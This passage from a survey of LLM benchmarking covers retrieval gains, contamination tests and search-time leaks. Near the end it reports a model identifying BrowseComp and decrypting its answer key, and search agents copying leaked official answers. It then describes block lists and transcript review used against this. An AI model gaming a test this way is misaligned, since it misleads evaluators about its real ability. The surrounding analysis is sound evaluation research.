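Xia turns these comparisons into a protocol with four conditions. Three are the closed-book, retrieval-augmented and oracle conditions. In the fourth, called full context, the model gets a long input that contains the evidence among much other text. The questions, the model, the answer format and the scoring stay the same throughout. If S is the score in each condition, the share of the possible gain that condition c recovers is

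R = (S_c − S_closed) / (S_oracle − S_closed).

In the example, R is 5/15, so the retrieved documents provided a third of the gain that the right text would have. Two systems that both gain 0.30 from their documents can have very different values of R. If oracle evidence would have added 0.40 for the first and 0.80 for the second, the first achieved 75% of its possible gain and the second 37.5%.

The ratio suits multiple-choice tests because a correction for guessing doesn't change it. The correction subtracts the same amount from all three scores and multiplies them by the same factor, and both cancel in the ratio. The correction does change the plain gain, from 5 points to 6.7 in the example.

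The ratio R is unreliable when the oracle evidence adds little. If the oracle score were 62% instead of 75%, one more correct answer out of 200 would raise R by 25 percentage points. R is meaningless when the oracle score is no higher than the closed-book score, and Xia marks those cases as invalid. Xia also reports the ordinary scores next to R, because R covers only the question groups where it is valid.

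Xia tested five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on questions with free-text answers. On artificial questions, the models gained less from the evidence when it was inside a long input than when they received it alone. On two sets of questions that require several facts, however, they did better with the full context than with the retrieved selection. Better search narrowed some of these gaps but did not reverse the result. The full context likely did better because it includes necessary passages that a search can miss.

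### From closed-book T5 to search on MMLU

In 2020, Adam Roberts, Colin Raffel and Noam Shazeer tested how much a language model could recall without documents. They trained Google's T5 model on questions and answers alone and found that larger versions recalled more.

*Atlas* (2022) compared its model with closed-book T5 on MMLU. Atlas combines a T5 model with a retriever that picks passages from Wikipedia and a web collection, and trains the two together. With 11 billion parameters and five training examples per subject, T5 scored 36.1% and Atlas 43.4%. When each model trained on the examples from all 57 subjects at once, T5 scored 43.5% and Atlas 56.4%. Across all sizes and training set-ups, Atlas led by 6.6 to 15.6 points.

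In the same study, at least one of the top 25 retrieved passages contained the exact text of the correct option for 30% of the questions. Atlas scored 55% on questions where the passages never contained it and 77% where it appeared more than 15 times. Part of that gap may not come from retrieval, because the model is more likely to already know terms that appear often.

In a manual check of 50 correctly answered questions, the passages stated everything needed in 13 cases and gave useful background, such as a figure that narrowed down the options, in 22. In 14 cases they contained nothing of obvious use, so the model probably knew the answer or guessed it. In the remaining case, a passage contained both the question and its answer.

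*REPLUG* (2023) showed that retrieval can also help a model without retraining. It gave Wikipedia passages to Codex, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model that outsiders could use but not modify. The method ran Codex on each question ten times, each time with a different passage, and averaged the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to passages that were more similar to the question. For example, if option B got a probability of 0.7 with a passage weighted 0.6 and 0.2 with a passage weighted 0.4, its final probability would be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50.

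Adding retrieved documents raised Codex's MMLU score from 68.3% to 71.4%. A retriever trained to prefer passages that improved a language model's predictions raised it to 71.8%. The gain was smallest in science and mathematics, at about one point. The study that reported these results describes the overall gains of 3.1 and 3.5 points as improvements of 4.5% and 5.1%, relative to the original score. Later studies also report relative gains, which makes the improvements look larger.

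### Better search on general exams

Most retrievers learn from short factual questions whose answers appear almost word for word in some document. Exam questions are longer, and the useful text may be an explanation of a method or a similar solved problem. In *ReasonIR*, Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025) built a retriever for such questions. They had a language model write about 100,000 hard questions, each based on a real document, and, for each one, a second document that looks relevant but doesn't help. The retriever learned to rank the real document above the generated one.

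Shao and colleagues tested several retrievers with the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on MMLU. The model scored 71.1% without retrieval, 72.0% with the older retriever Contriever, 74.1% with the stronger GRIT-7B, and 75.0% with their own new retriever. All the retrievers searched the same text, so the gain ranged from 0.9 to 3.9 points depending only on the retriever. The best score rose to 75.6% when the model first expanded the question into a longer query.

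The result on GPQA looks more impressive but is less certain. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 31.3% to 38.4%, a relative gain of 22.6%. These percentages fit a set of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, which makes the gain 14 questions. With four options, a model would score 31.3% if it could answer about 8% of the questions and guessed on the rest. Guessing again could easily change its score by up to 16 questions in either direction. The 38.4% is also the best of eight combinations of retriever and query. The model scored 35.4% when the new retriever used the longer queries that had helped on MMLU.

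Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, concentrated on the text being searched. Their collection, CompactDS, has 380 billion words from filtered web pages, Wikipedia, books, educational material, scientific papers and question-and-answer forums. It works in three steps:

1. A fast, approximate search picks candidates, up to 1,000 in the main tests, from 1.9 billion passages of 256 words each.
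2. A more accurate model ranks the candidates again.
3. The best passages, usually three or ten, go in front of the question, with the most relevant one closest to it.

With retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 39.8% to 53.1%, about three quarters of the way to the 57.8% that the much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored without documents.

Lyu and colleagues also estimated how much better the system could do. For each question, they took 100 retrieved passages and kept the three that most increased the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With these, the 8B model scored 63.1% on MMLU-Pro, so ordinary retrieval achieved 57% of the possible gain. But this method uses the answer key to choose passages, and a few of the 100 may raise the correct answer's probability by chance, which would make the estimate of the possible gain too high.

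### Medical exams

Medicine seems well suited to retrieval because it has large, reliable text collections and exams that depend heavily on facts. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues tested 41 combinations of text collection, retriever and model on MIRAGE, a benchmark of five sets of medical multiple-choice questions. Retrieval improved accuracy by up to 18%, which supports this view.

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*. They tested five open models with four search methods and four collections: research abstracts from PubMed, medical textbooks, and two sets of health questions and answers from the public. Three of their ten question sets were multiple choice: MedQA and MedMCQA, both from medical exams, and the medical subjects in MMLU.

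The table compares this study with the two from 2025. For the medical sets, the score with retrieval comes from whichever collection worked best.

| Study | Model | Questions | Closed-book | With retrieval | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 71.1 | 75.6 | +4.5 |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | GPQA | 31.3 | 38.4 | +7.1 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 68.9 | 75.3 | +6.4 |
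| Lyu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | +13.3 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU-Pro | 57.8 | 65.4 | +7.6 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | GPQA | 29.9 | 32.4 | +2.5 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | GPQA | about 61 | about 57 | about −4 |
| Lyu and colleagues | QwQ 32B | GPQA Diamond | 58.1 | 63.1 | +5.0 |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Medical sets | 75.7 | 72.3 | −3.4 |
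| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Medical sets | 82.8 | 80.9 | −1.9 |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Medical sets | 83.3 | 81.4 | −1.9 |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Medical sets | 86.4 | 86.9 | +0.5 |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Qwen2.5 72B | Medical sets | 85.6 | 84.9 | −0.7 |

Retrieval lowered the medical scores of all three small models, even with the best collection. Llama 3.1 70B fell by 4.1 points with one of the public collections, although Nourbakhsh and colleagues say that the two large models stayed within one or two points of their closed-book scores.

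### Why the studies disagree

Model size explains only part of the difference. Lyu and colleagues found that retrieval helped the 8B model more than the 70B model on MMLU-Pro, as one would expect if the larger model already knew more of the facts. In the medical study, however, the small models did worst. Both results make sense if small models benefit more from good documents but are also more easily misled by poor ones, so that the outcome would depend on the quality of the search.

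On GPQA, Llama 3.3 70B did worse with documents, although Lyu and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across benchmarks and model sizes. They suggest that the larger model's better step-by-step reasoning had already raised its closed-book score a great deal, which would explain a small gain but not a loss. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model with a similar closed-book score, gained 5 points with documents on the Diamond questions, but that gain amounts to only ten questions.

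The choice of text collection matters a great deal on general exams. With the same approximate search, Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.9% on MMLU-Pro with the version of Wikipedia that most retrieval research uses, 47.4% with only educational text, and 47.7% with all of CompactDS. Educational text alone therefore provided nearly all of the benefit on MMLU-Pro, although Lyu and colleagues stress the value of variety, and the full collection did best on average across their benchmarks. This doesn't explain the medical results, where textbooks helped no more than research abstracts.

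The medical study used four fairly simple search methods. Two match words, one matches meanings learned from PubMed searches, and one combines both approaches. Their scores were usually within a point or two of each other. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the choice of retriever matters little, but they did not test a retriever trained for exam questions, which is the kind that raised scores on MMLU.

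Questions also differ in whether any document is likely to contain the answer. A typical MedQA question describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis or the next step, and no article is about that patient. PubMedQA asks yes/no/maybe questions based on the findings of particular research papers, so a search of PubMed can find the paper itself. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested 100 of these questions for which every search method had found sufficient evidence, and the best methods raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 41% to 66%. MIRAGE includes PubMedQA, which may account for some of its larger gains.

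The medical study also seems to have had trouble reading the models' answers. When Llama 3.1 8B received ten worked examples before each question, its accuracy fell from 83% to 10%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was probably not producing readable answers. Five retrieved documents also make the prompt much longer, which could have caused some of the same failures. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary search doesn't reliably help on medical exams, but weaker evidence that the documents themselves misled the small models.

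### Clutter and contradiction

Even good evidence doesn't always help. On the 100 PubMedQA questions, Qwen2.5 72B scored 38% closed-book and between 35% and 38% with documents that contained the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that models make poor use of evidence, though they acknowledge that they did not measure this directly. Adding 20 unrelated documents lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score from 66% to 26%, below both its closed-book score and the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. The unrelated documents must have pushed the model toward certain wrong answers, perhaps toward "maybe".

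Retrieved documents help on some questions and hurt on others, so a system could search only when it expects to benefit. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) tested this idea in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, using three sets of short-answer questions with Falcon3-10B and one other model. Wikipedia passages improved Falcon3's answers on average, but they made more than 30% of its answers worse on HotpotQA, a set of multi-fact questions. The study scored answers on a continuous scale of similarity to a reference answer, so "worse" includes small changes in wording as well as right answers turned wrong.

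Dado and colleagues then tried to predict which questions would benefit from retrieval. Methods that used only the question and general statistics about the collection failed. The most accurate methods also used the retrieved passages and the answers the model wrote, which takes extra computation. A method based on the model's internal state before it answered came fairly close with less computation. Searching only when a method predicted a gain gave better answers than searching every time.

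Contradictory documents instead test whether a model relies on its memory or on the text it is given. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that training affects which one it relies on. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro questions in health, economics, law and psychology, placing eight documents before each question. Depending on the version, none, four or all of the documents came from the question's subject. They then tested the models with documents supporting the correct answer, with documents supporting a wrong one, and with no documents.

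The models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the correct answer, but worse when the documents supported a wrong answer or when there were none. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain that a model that can find information in the text has less need to store it in its weights. A large gain from retrieval may therefore be partly due to such training lowering the model's closed-book score.

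The same study found a related effect in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. With the total amount of text held fixed, closed-book accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose as the models read longer passages at a time, up to about 2,048 tokens, and then fell. The largest of these models had only 750 million parameters, so the best length may be very different for leading models.

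### When stored knowledge runs out

If a model recalls common facts more reliably than rare ones, retrieved documents should help most with the rare ones. Alex Mallen and colleagues tested this in 2022 with PopQA, a set of short-answer questions about people, places and works ranging from famous to obscure. Models did much worse on obscure subjects, and retrieval helped there. On well-known subjects, retrieved text sometimes misled large models that would have answered correctly without it.

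Popularity is only a rough guide to what a model has read. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched the public training text of the nanochat models, 97 million educational web pages, for answers to the questions in two short-answer sets, Natural Questions and SQuAD. They had another language model check that each page they found answered the question. They found support for 66% of the questions in Natural Questions and 71% of those in SQuAD.

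A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters, tested closed-book on Natural Questions, correctly answered 19.6% of the supported questions, whose answers appear in its training text, but only 0.8% of the unsupported ones. Having a fact in the training text was therefore nearly always necessary but usually not enough. The model was at least twice as likely to recall facts that appeared in more than 50 pages as facts that appeared in five or fewer. Adding a training passage that contained the answer raised accuracy on the supported questions from 19.6% to 46.8%, so the documents helped even with facts that were already in the training text.

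Stored knowledge also seems to help a model understand the passages it is given. Given SQuAD's original paragraphs, the same model scored 67.2% on the supported questions and 55.4% on the unsupported ones, though part of this difference may arise because questions about facts that are common on the web are easier. Irrelevant passages lowered accuracy in another 1.9-billion-parameter version of nanochat, from 49% to 45% with one added passage and to 38% with four. These are very small models, so the percentages are a poor guide to the performance of leading models, which store far more knowledge.

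PopQA and NanoKnow are not multiple-choice tests, but *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) attempts a similar split with 3,266 multiple-choice questions about wine, each based on a documented fact. Three language models judged whether each question could be answered without its source fact. They marked 1,601 as answerable, and the other 1,665 supposedly depend on the source. Sixteen model configurations then answered all the questions without source text, and on average they scored 32.6 points higher on the questions marked answerable.

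Khudov interprets the gap as the part of the models' wine knowledge that comes from memory. The split can't support that conclusion, because it depends on what other language models already know. Models tend to know the same things, so questions that three of them can answer will be easier for the rest. Without a source, the best models also scored about 70% on the questions that supposedly need one, which corresponds to knowing about 60% of the answers after the usual correction for guessing. In a sample of 50 questions, the model panel classified about 83% as solvable without the source, but human reviewers solved only about 12%. A better test would give the models the source facts and measure how much their scores rise on each group of questions.

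### Adding a search engine

Web search doesn't always help more than a fixed collection, even though it reaches far more text. Lyu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B passages from Google results after removing paragraphs that repeated the test questions. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 39.8% to 42.8%, while passages from their own collection raised it to 53.1%. Some pages blocked the program that fetched them, and search engines rank pages for people, who can open a link and look around.

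A model can also search repeatedly, reading the results and writing new queries as it works. QwQ 32B did this in a system called Search-o1 and scored 63.6% on GPQA Diamond. The same model scored 63.1%, one question fewer out of 198, when Lyu and colleagues gave it the results of a single Google search, and it got the same score with a single search of CompactDS. All three scores were at least 5 points above the model's closed-book 58.1% and about twice the 34% that GPQA's non-experts scored with access to the whole web.

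Developers often publish two scores for Humanity's Last Exam, one with tools and one without. The difference can reflect more than retrieval, because "tools" can include running code as well as searching, and code helps with calculations that need no documents. The difference may also understate how much search helps with expert questions in general, because the exam's makers removed questions that were easy to look up.

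### Splitting a score between model and retriever

Comparing gains in percentage points has a further problem, because the same improvement in search adds fewer points when a model is already near the top. Item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty on one scale, can correct for this. In 2024 Gauthier Guinet and colleagues applied it to retrieval-augmented systems by dividing a system's ability θ into parts:

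θ = θ_model + θ_retriever + θ_prompt,

where the last part depends on how many worked examples the prompt contains. To estimate the parts separately, researchers have to test each model with several retrievers, and each retriever with several models, on the same questions.

Suppose a question has a guessing floor of 0.25 and a discrimination (a in the earlier formula) of 1. In this example, a weak model has an ability of 0, a strong model has an ability of 1, and a good retriever adds 0.8 to either model's ability. The prompt is the same throughout.

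| Question | Model | Chance of a right answer without retriever | With retriever | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (b = 0.5) | Weak | 53.3% | 68.1% | 14.8 |
| Hard (b = 0.5) | Strong | 71.7% | 83.9% | 12.2 |
| Easy (b = −2) | Weak | 91.1% | 95.7% | 4.6 |
| Easy (b = −2) | Strong | 96.4% | 98.4% | 2.0 |

The retriever is equally good in all four rows, but the gain ranges from 2 to 15 points. The same effect may explain some of the difference between the published gains on MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

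Guinet and colleagues used multiple-choice exams that a language model wrote from a particular set of documents. They found that choosing the right retriever often improved results more than switching to a larger model, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues found the opposite in medicine. The exams may explain much of this difference, since the answer to every question was in the documents that the retriever searched, which isn't guaranteed for a medical exam.

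The formula also assumes that a retriever adds the same amount to every model's ability. In the GPQA results, however, the same search helped Llama 3.1 8B and hurt Llama 3.3 70B. To allow for this, the formula would need a separate term for each pairing of model and retriever, and then no single number could describe what the retriever contributes.

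## Has the model seen the test questions before?

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data or in pages it retrieves during the test. Before Lyu and colleagues gave a model passages from Google, they had to delete paragraphs that repeated the test questions. Language models train on text from the same web, so their training data may also contain the questions.

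### Knowing a fact and remembering a question

A model that knows air is mostly nitrogen can answer a reworded or translated version of ARC's question about the main element in air. If it has memorized the item, it may have learned only that the word "nitrogen", or the letter next to it, follows that exact text. Many cases involve both memorization and knowledge, because a model can learn a real fact from a leaked question, as students do from past papers.

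Even then the score misleads, because people use a benchmark to estimate how a model will do on questions outside it. Suppose that a model would answer a share A of unseen questions correctly and has memorized the answers to a share m of the test, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Its score is m + (1 − m)A, which is too high by

m(1 − A).

If m is 10%, the excess is half a point for a model that would have scored 95% without the leak, 4 points at 60%, and 8 points at 20%. The same leak therefore inflates scores far more on a hard benchmark than on a saturated one.

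### How public questions get into training text

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists four ways that test questions can get into a model's training data. A web crawler can copy the benchmark's own files, or it can copy blog posts and teaching materials that repeat the questions. The question-and-answer sets that developers use to train chatbots may include test items, and a developer can also add them on purpose to raise a score. Multiple-choice questions are especially exposed because many, including MMLU's, were on the web before anyone made a benchmark of them.

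Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. For 13.8% of them, the top five search results contained both much of the question's wording and the correct answer. Nine questions are too few to give a reliable rate for a single subject, and the highest rate, 66.7% in philosophy, is six questions out of nine.

Finding a test question on the web doesn't prove that a model memorized it. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found leaked copies of 1% to 47% of the test questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, depending on the benchmark. Models generally scored much higher on the leaked questions in ARC and HellaSwag, but leaks made little difference on MMLU.

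Developers try to filter test questions out of their training data. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training text for runs of 13 tokens that also appeared in a test, and Google used runs of eight for its PaLM model. Lightly reworded questions get past such filters. Benchmark makers also insert a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to exclude the file. This fails when someone republishes the questions without the string. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports copies of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam from which third parties had removed the string.

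Outsiders can check directly for leaked test questions only if the training text is public. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, searched two large public collections, the Pile and C4, for questions from seven benchmarks. Human judges found matching text for 23 of the 100 questions they checked. Most leading companies keep their training data secret, so Deng and colleagues also devised a test that requires access only to the model.

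### Asking for a wrong option

The idea is that a model can work out a correct answer from knowledge, but it has no such way to find the exact wording of a wrong one. The test has four steps:

1. A program discards questions whose options are easy to guess, such as yes/no options, mathematical symbols, or options that closely resemble each other.
2. It replaces one distractor in each remaining question with a blank.
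3. The model sees the stem, the other options and the key, and has to fill in the blank without copying another option.
4. The program counts how often the reply matches the missing distractor exactly.

One MMLU question asks which option is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States, and the correct answer is China. When option C was hidden, ChatGPT filled in "Drug traffickers", which was the original text. The table shows how often four models reproduced a hidden option.

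| Benchmark | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52% | 57% | 0% | 1% |
| TruthfulQA | 12% | 10% | 2% | 15% |
| OpenBookQA | 1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

To check that the method detects memorization, Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test questions, and its rate of exact matches rose to almost 100%. But a model that hasn't seen a question may sometimes produce an exact match too. If three options are spring, summer and autumn, it can supply the fourth. Exact matches are also much easier for short options than for HellaSwag's long sentences, so the differences between benchmarks partly reflect the length of their options.

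A low rate doesn't rule out exposure to the test questions either. Deng and colleagues found that most of the open models they tried tended to give the correct answer whatever the instructions, so Llama's 0% may only reflect a failure to follow the instructions. The test also doesn't measure how much exposure affected the score, since a model that reproduces "Drug traffickers" might have identified China as a state without having seen the question.

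*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could reproduce hidden answer options. All three reproduced far fewer in newly generated questions on machine learning and finance than in existing benchmarks of the same style, including part of MMLU-Pro. The few successes on the new questions suggest how often a model can guess a hidden option without having seen the question.

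Estimates of memorization depend heavily on what counts as a match. Reddy M and Karmakar report "memorization signals" for 72.5% of their MMLU questions, averaged over six models, but the models reproduced the hidden option exactly only 14.2% of the time. The larger figure also counts replies that share half their words with the option, and cases where the model filled in a word missing from the stem. Language models learn to predict missing words from context, so they can do this for text they have never seen. DeepSeek-R1 had 76.6% partial matches and no exact ones, probably because the program compared its long written reasoning with the option.

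### Rewording the questions and building a fresh set

If a model has memorized only the wording of a question, its accuracy should fall when someone rewords the question. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions in two ways, once in entirely different words and once with the main subject described instead of named. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on the first version and 54.5% on the second.

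The drop has other possible explanations. When a question describes a person or law instead of naming it, the model also has to work out what the description refers to. A rewrite can also lose a detail that decides the answer, which is a particular risk in law, one of the two subjects where accuracy fell most. The sample is also small. GPT-4o's score rose by 9 points on the reworded questions, and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the originals, which suggests that the scoring failed to read its answers correctly.

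Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-CF* as a replacement for MMLU. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public web pages, cleaned them, selected 50,000 that GPT-4o rated as moderately hard, and kept those that three language models judged to be of high quality. They then reworded the question stems, shuffled the options, and replaced a random option with "None of the other choices" in about half of the questions. They published 10,000 of the questions and kept another 10,000 secret.

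They also measured accuracy on the secret questions after each change, so a reader can see where the difference from MMLU comes from.

| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% | 71.4% | 68.1% |
| New questions, unchanged | 79.8% | 65.3% | 63.8% |
| Stems reworded | 78.6% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| Options also shuffled | 77.9% | 62.8% | 61.8% |
| "None of the other choices" also added | 73.4% | 58.2% | 57.1% |

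Zhao and colleagues cite GPT-4o's fall from 88.0% on MMLU to 73.4% on their new benchmark as evidence that the benchmark is harder and free of contamination. But GPT-4o had already lost 8.2 of those 14.6 points before they altered the questions, which they had deliberately chosen to be harder than MMLU's. Some of the new answer keys may also be wrong, since only language models checked them. Rewording the questions and shuffling the answer choices together lowered GPT-4o's score by only 1.9 points, and this is the part of the drop most likely to come from memorized wording.

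Testing with reworded questions could also miss some contamination. The new questions came from public websites, so models may have trained on the originals, and a model that has learned a question and its answer may still recognize the question when it is reworded.

Comparing models partly controls for differences in difficulty, since harder questions should lower the scores of similar models by similar amounts. Llama 3.3 70B beat Llama 3 70B by 4.3 points on MMLU, but the two scored almost the same on the new set (68.8% and 68.9%). The newer model may have had more exposure to MMLU, although its developers could also have tuned it for MMLU's style without using the questions.

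Comparing scores on the published and private halves of the test can reveal contamination later. Before publication, nearly all models' scores on the two halves differed by less than a point. If a future model does much better on the published half, it has probably seen those questions.

### Replacing the correct option

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which becomes the correct answer. The model can no longer pick a memorized answer and has to reject all the other options.

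They applied this to 13,346 MMLU questions and to 950 questions from UNED-Access 2024, a set of Spanish university-entrance questions that has never been public. The table shows accuracy in each set's original language.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, replaced | UNED, original | UNED, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 93% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 89% | 62% |
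| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 84% | 69% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% | 77% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 72% | 60% | 77% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 68% | 10% |

On average, models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on UNED. These are relative losses, so GPT-4o's drop from 84% to 58% counts as a 31% loss. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on memorization.

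The private questions are the best evidence that memorization doesn't explain the whole drop, because the models had almost certainly not seen them and still lost half their accuracy. GPT-3.5 scored 9%, far below the 25% it would get by guessing, so it must have been avoiding the new option, "none of the above". Exam writers often use it as a distractor, and a model can learn that it is rarely correct. Some questions also ask for the best answer, so removing the correct option can make the second-best one a reasonable choice. The prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, and the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were among those that lost the least accuracy.

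Only the 7-point difference between the two sets could reflect contamination, and it could also come from their differences in subject and difficulty. Sánchez Salido and colleagues looked for a second sign of contamination by comparing each set with a professional translation, which models are less likely to have seen. They write that models lose more on the original versions, but their averages show larger losses on the translations, with 58.4% on the Spanish MMLU against 56.9% on the English, and 50.2% on the translated UNED questions against 49.8% on the originals. These differences are too small to support either conclusion.

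The results fit those for MMLU-CF, where "None of the other choices" was the correct answer to only about one question in eight. If GPT-4o's whole loss of 4.5 points came from those questions, its accuracy on them fell by about 36 points, somewhat more than its 26-point drop on MMLU. The option seems hard for models whether or not they have seen the question.

### Finding the answers during the test

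A model with web search can find a benchmark's questions and answers even if they weren't in its training data. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that this can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

Han and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often three Perplexity search agents found a benchmark online while answering its questions. The agents answered all the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA. Hugging Face hosts many datasets, so a program flagged a question if the agent had retrieved a page from that site with the benchmark's name in its address. It flagged about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.9% to 4.2% in GPQA and about 1% in SimpleQA. In one case, an agent found the official answer, saw that it differed from its own calculation, and gave the official one.

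On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research was over 20 points more accurate on the flagged questions than on the others. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, which suggests the leaked answers caused much of the difference. Over the whole exam, the effect is about half a point at most.

The researchers also limited searches to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that newer pages had helped, perhaps by repeating the questions. But the date limit also removes legitimate sources and is unreliable for pages without a recorded date. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the 3% may not apply to them, though the program could not detect leaks on other sites.

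In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research answer six sets of medical questions, and used a language model to judge whether each page the agent opened revealed the answer. The agent opened such a page for about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set from Indian medical entrance exams, about 8% in MMLU's medical subjects, and 2% in a medical subset of Humanity's Last Exam.

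On MMLU, the agent's working answer was right 18% of the time just before it found the official answer and 82% just after. The 18% figure is artificially low because Wang and colleagues counted turns without an answer as wrong. Some websites list the options in a different order, which misled the agent at first.

The leaks explain only part of the gain from search. Tongyi Deep Research scored 72.5% on MedMCQA without search and 87.3% with it. With search, it got about 95% of the questions with leaked answers right, compared with 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leaks raised its score by about 2.4 points, or a sixth of the gain.

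Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can hardly have raised its score. The line between a leak and good research is unclear for some test sets. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to rely on curated sources such as PubMed, found no leaked MedQA answers but had a 78% leak rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

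An agent may even search for a test's answers. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that the model identified the test it was taking as BrowseComp, a test of web research, and decrypted the protected answers.

### Blocked sites and transcript review

Anthropic later corrected Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores in the model's system card, the report that accompanies its release. In the multi-agent test, where several copies of the model worked together, an improved detection program flagged 11 more answers that relied on leaks. Anthropic blocked the pages containing the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent test, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers as wrong without rerunning the questions.

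When testing Claude Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked pages known to discuss the exam, both in search results and when the model tried to open them. Claude Opus 4.6 then read every transcript for signs that the model had taken an answer from such a page, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong. An online summary of the system card gives the scores as 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them.

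Marking these answers as wrong can make a score slightly too low, as the 8 out of 11 suggest. The greater risk is that leaks go unnoticed, since a block list covers only known pages and a reviewer can miss a copied answer that the model presents as its own reasoning. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using several layers of filters and releasing full transcripts so that outsiders can also look for leaks. Wang and colleagues would go further and have every agent search the same closed collection of documents. That would make comparisons fairer but wouldn't test how well an agent searches the live web.

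### Keeping the questions private

Web crawlers and search agents can't access private questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis doubled the share of its Intelligence Index based on private test sets or held-out answers to 40% to prevent gaming. In October, the share was 60%, according to the firm. Scale AI keeps a private set of questions for Humanity's Last Exam to check whether models do suspiciously well on the public ones.

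Outsiders can't check a private test for wrong answer keys or for options that give away the answer, so readers have to trust the organization that runs it. Independent researchers found the wrong keys in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam because they could read every item. Private tests also aren't fully private, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to a server that the model's developer controls.

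Some testers publish their questions but withhold the answers, as with CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. Outsiders can then judge whether the questions make sense, but not whether the answers are right. A developer could also still pay experts to solve the problems and train a model on their solutions.

Another compromise is to publish part of the test and keep the rest secret. In MMLU-CF, the public and secret halves went through the same process, so an outsider who finds that 5% of the public answer keys are wrong can expect about the same in the secret half. Artificial Analysis also publishes part of AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, but adjusted that part so that models score about the same on it as on the private questions. Matching scores don't guarantee matching error rates, so an audit of the public part would reveal less about the rest.

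## Does a score measure knowledge or reasoning?

A language model can answer a test question without working it out if it has seen the question before or read the conclusion elsewhere, which makes it hard to say what "reasoning" means here. One workable definition is that a question needs reasoning when the solver must combine several statements or calculate, because no single statement it has stored or can find gives the answer. ARC's barometer question doesn't need reasoning in this sense, because one sentence about barometers and air pressure answers it.

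The question about a rocket that escapes Earth's gravity comes closer. Clark and colleagues found no sentence in the ARC Corpus about what happens to such a rocket, but they found several on mass, weight and gravity. One explains that weight is the force something feels because of gravity, so a brick weighs less in deep space than near the ground. A solver can start from there:

1. Weight is the pull of gravity on an object.
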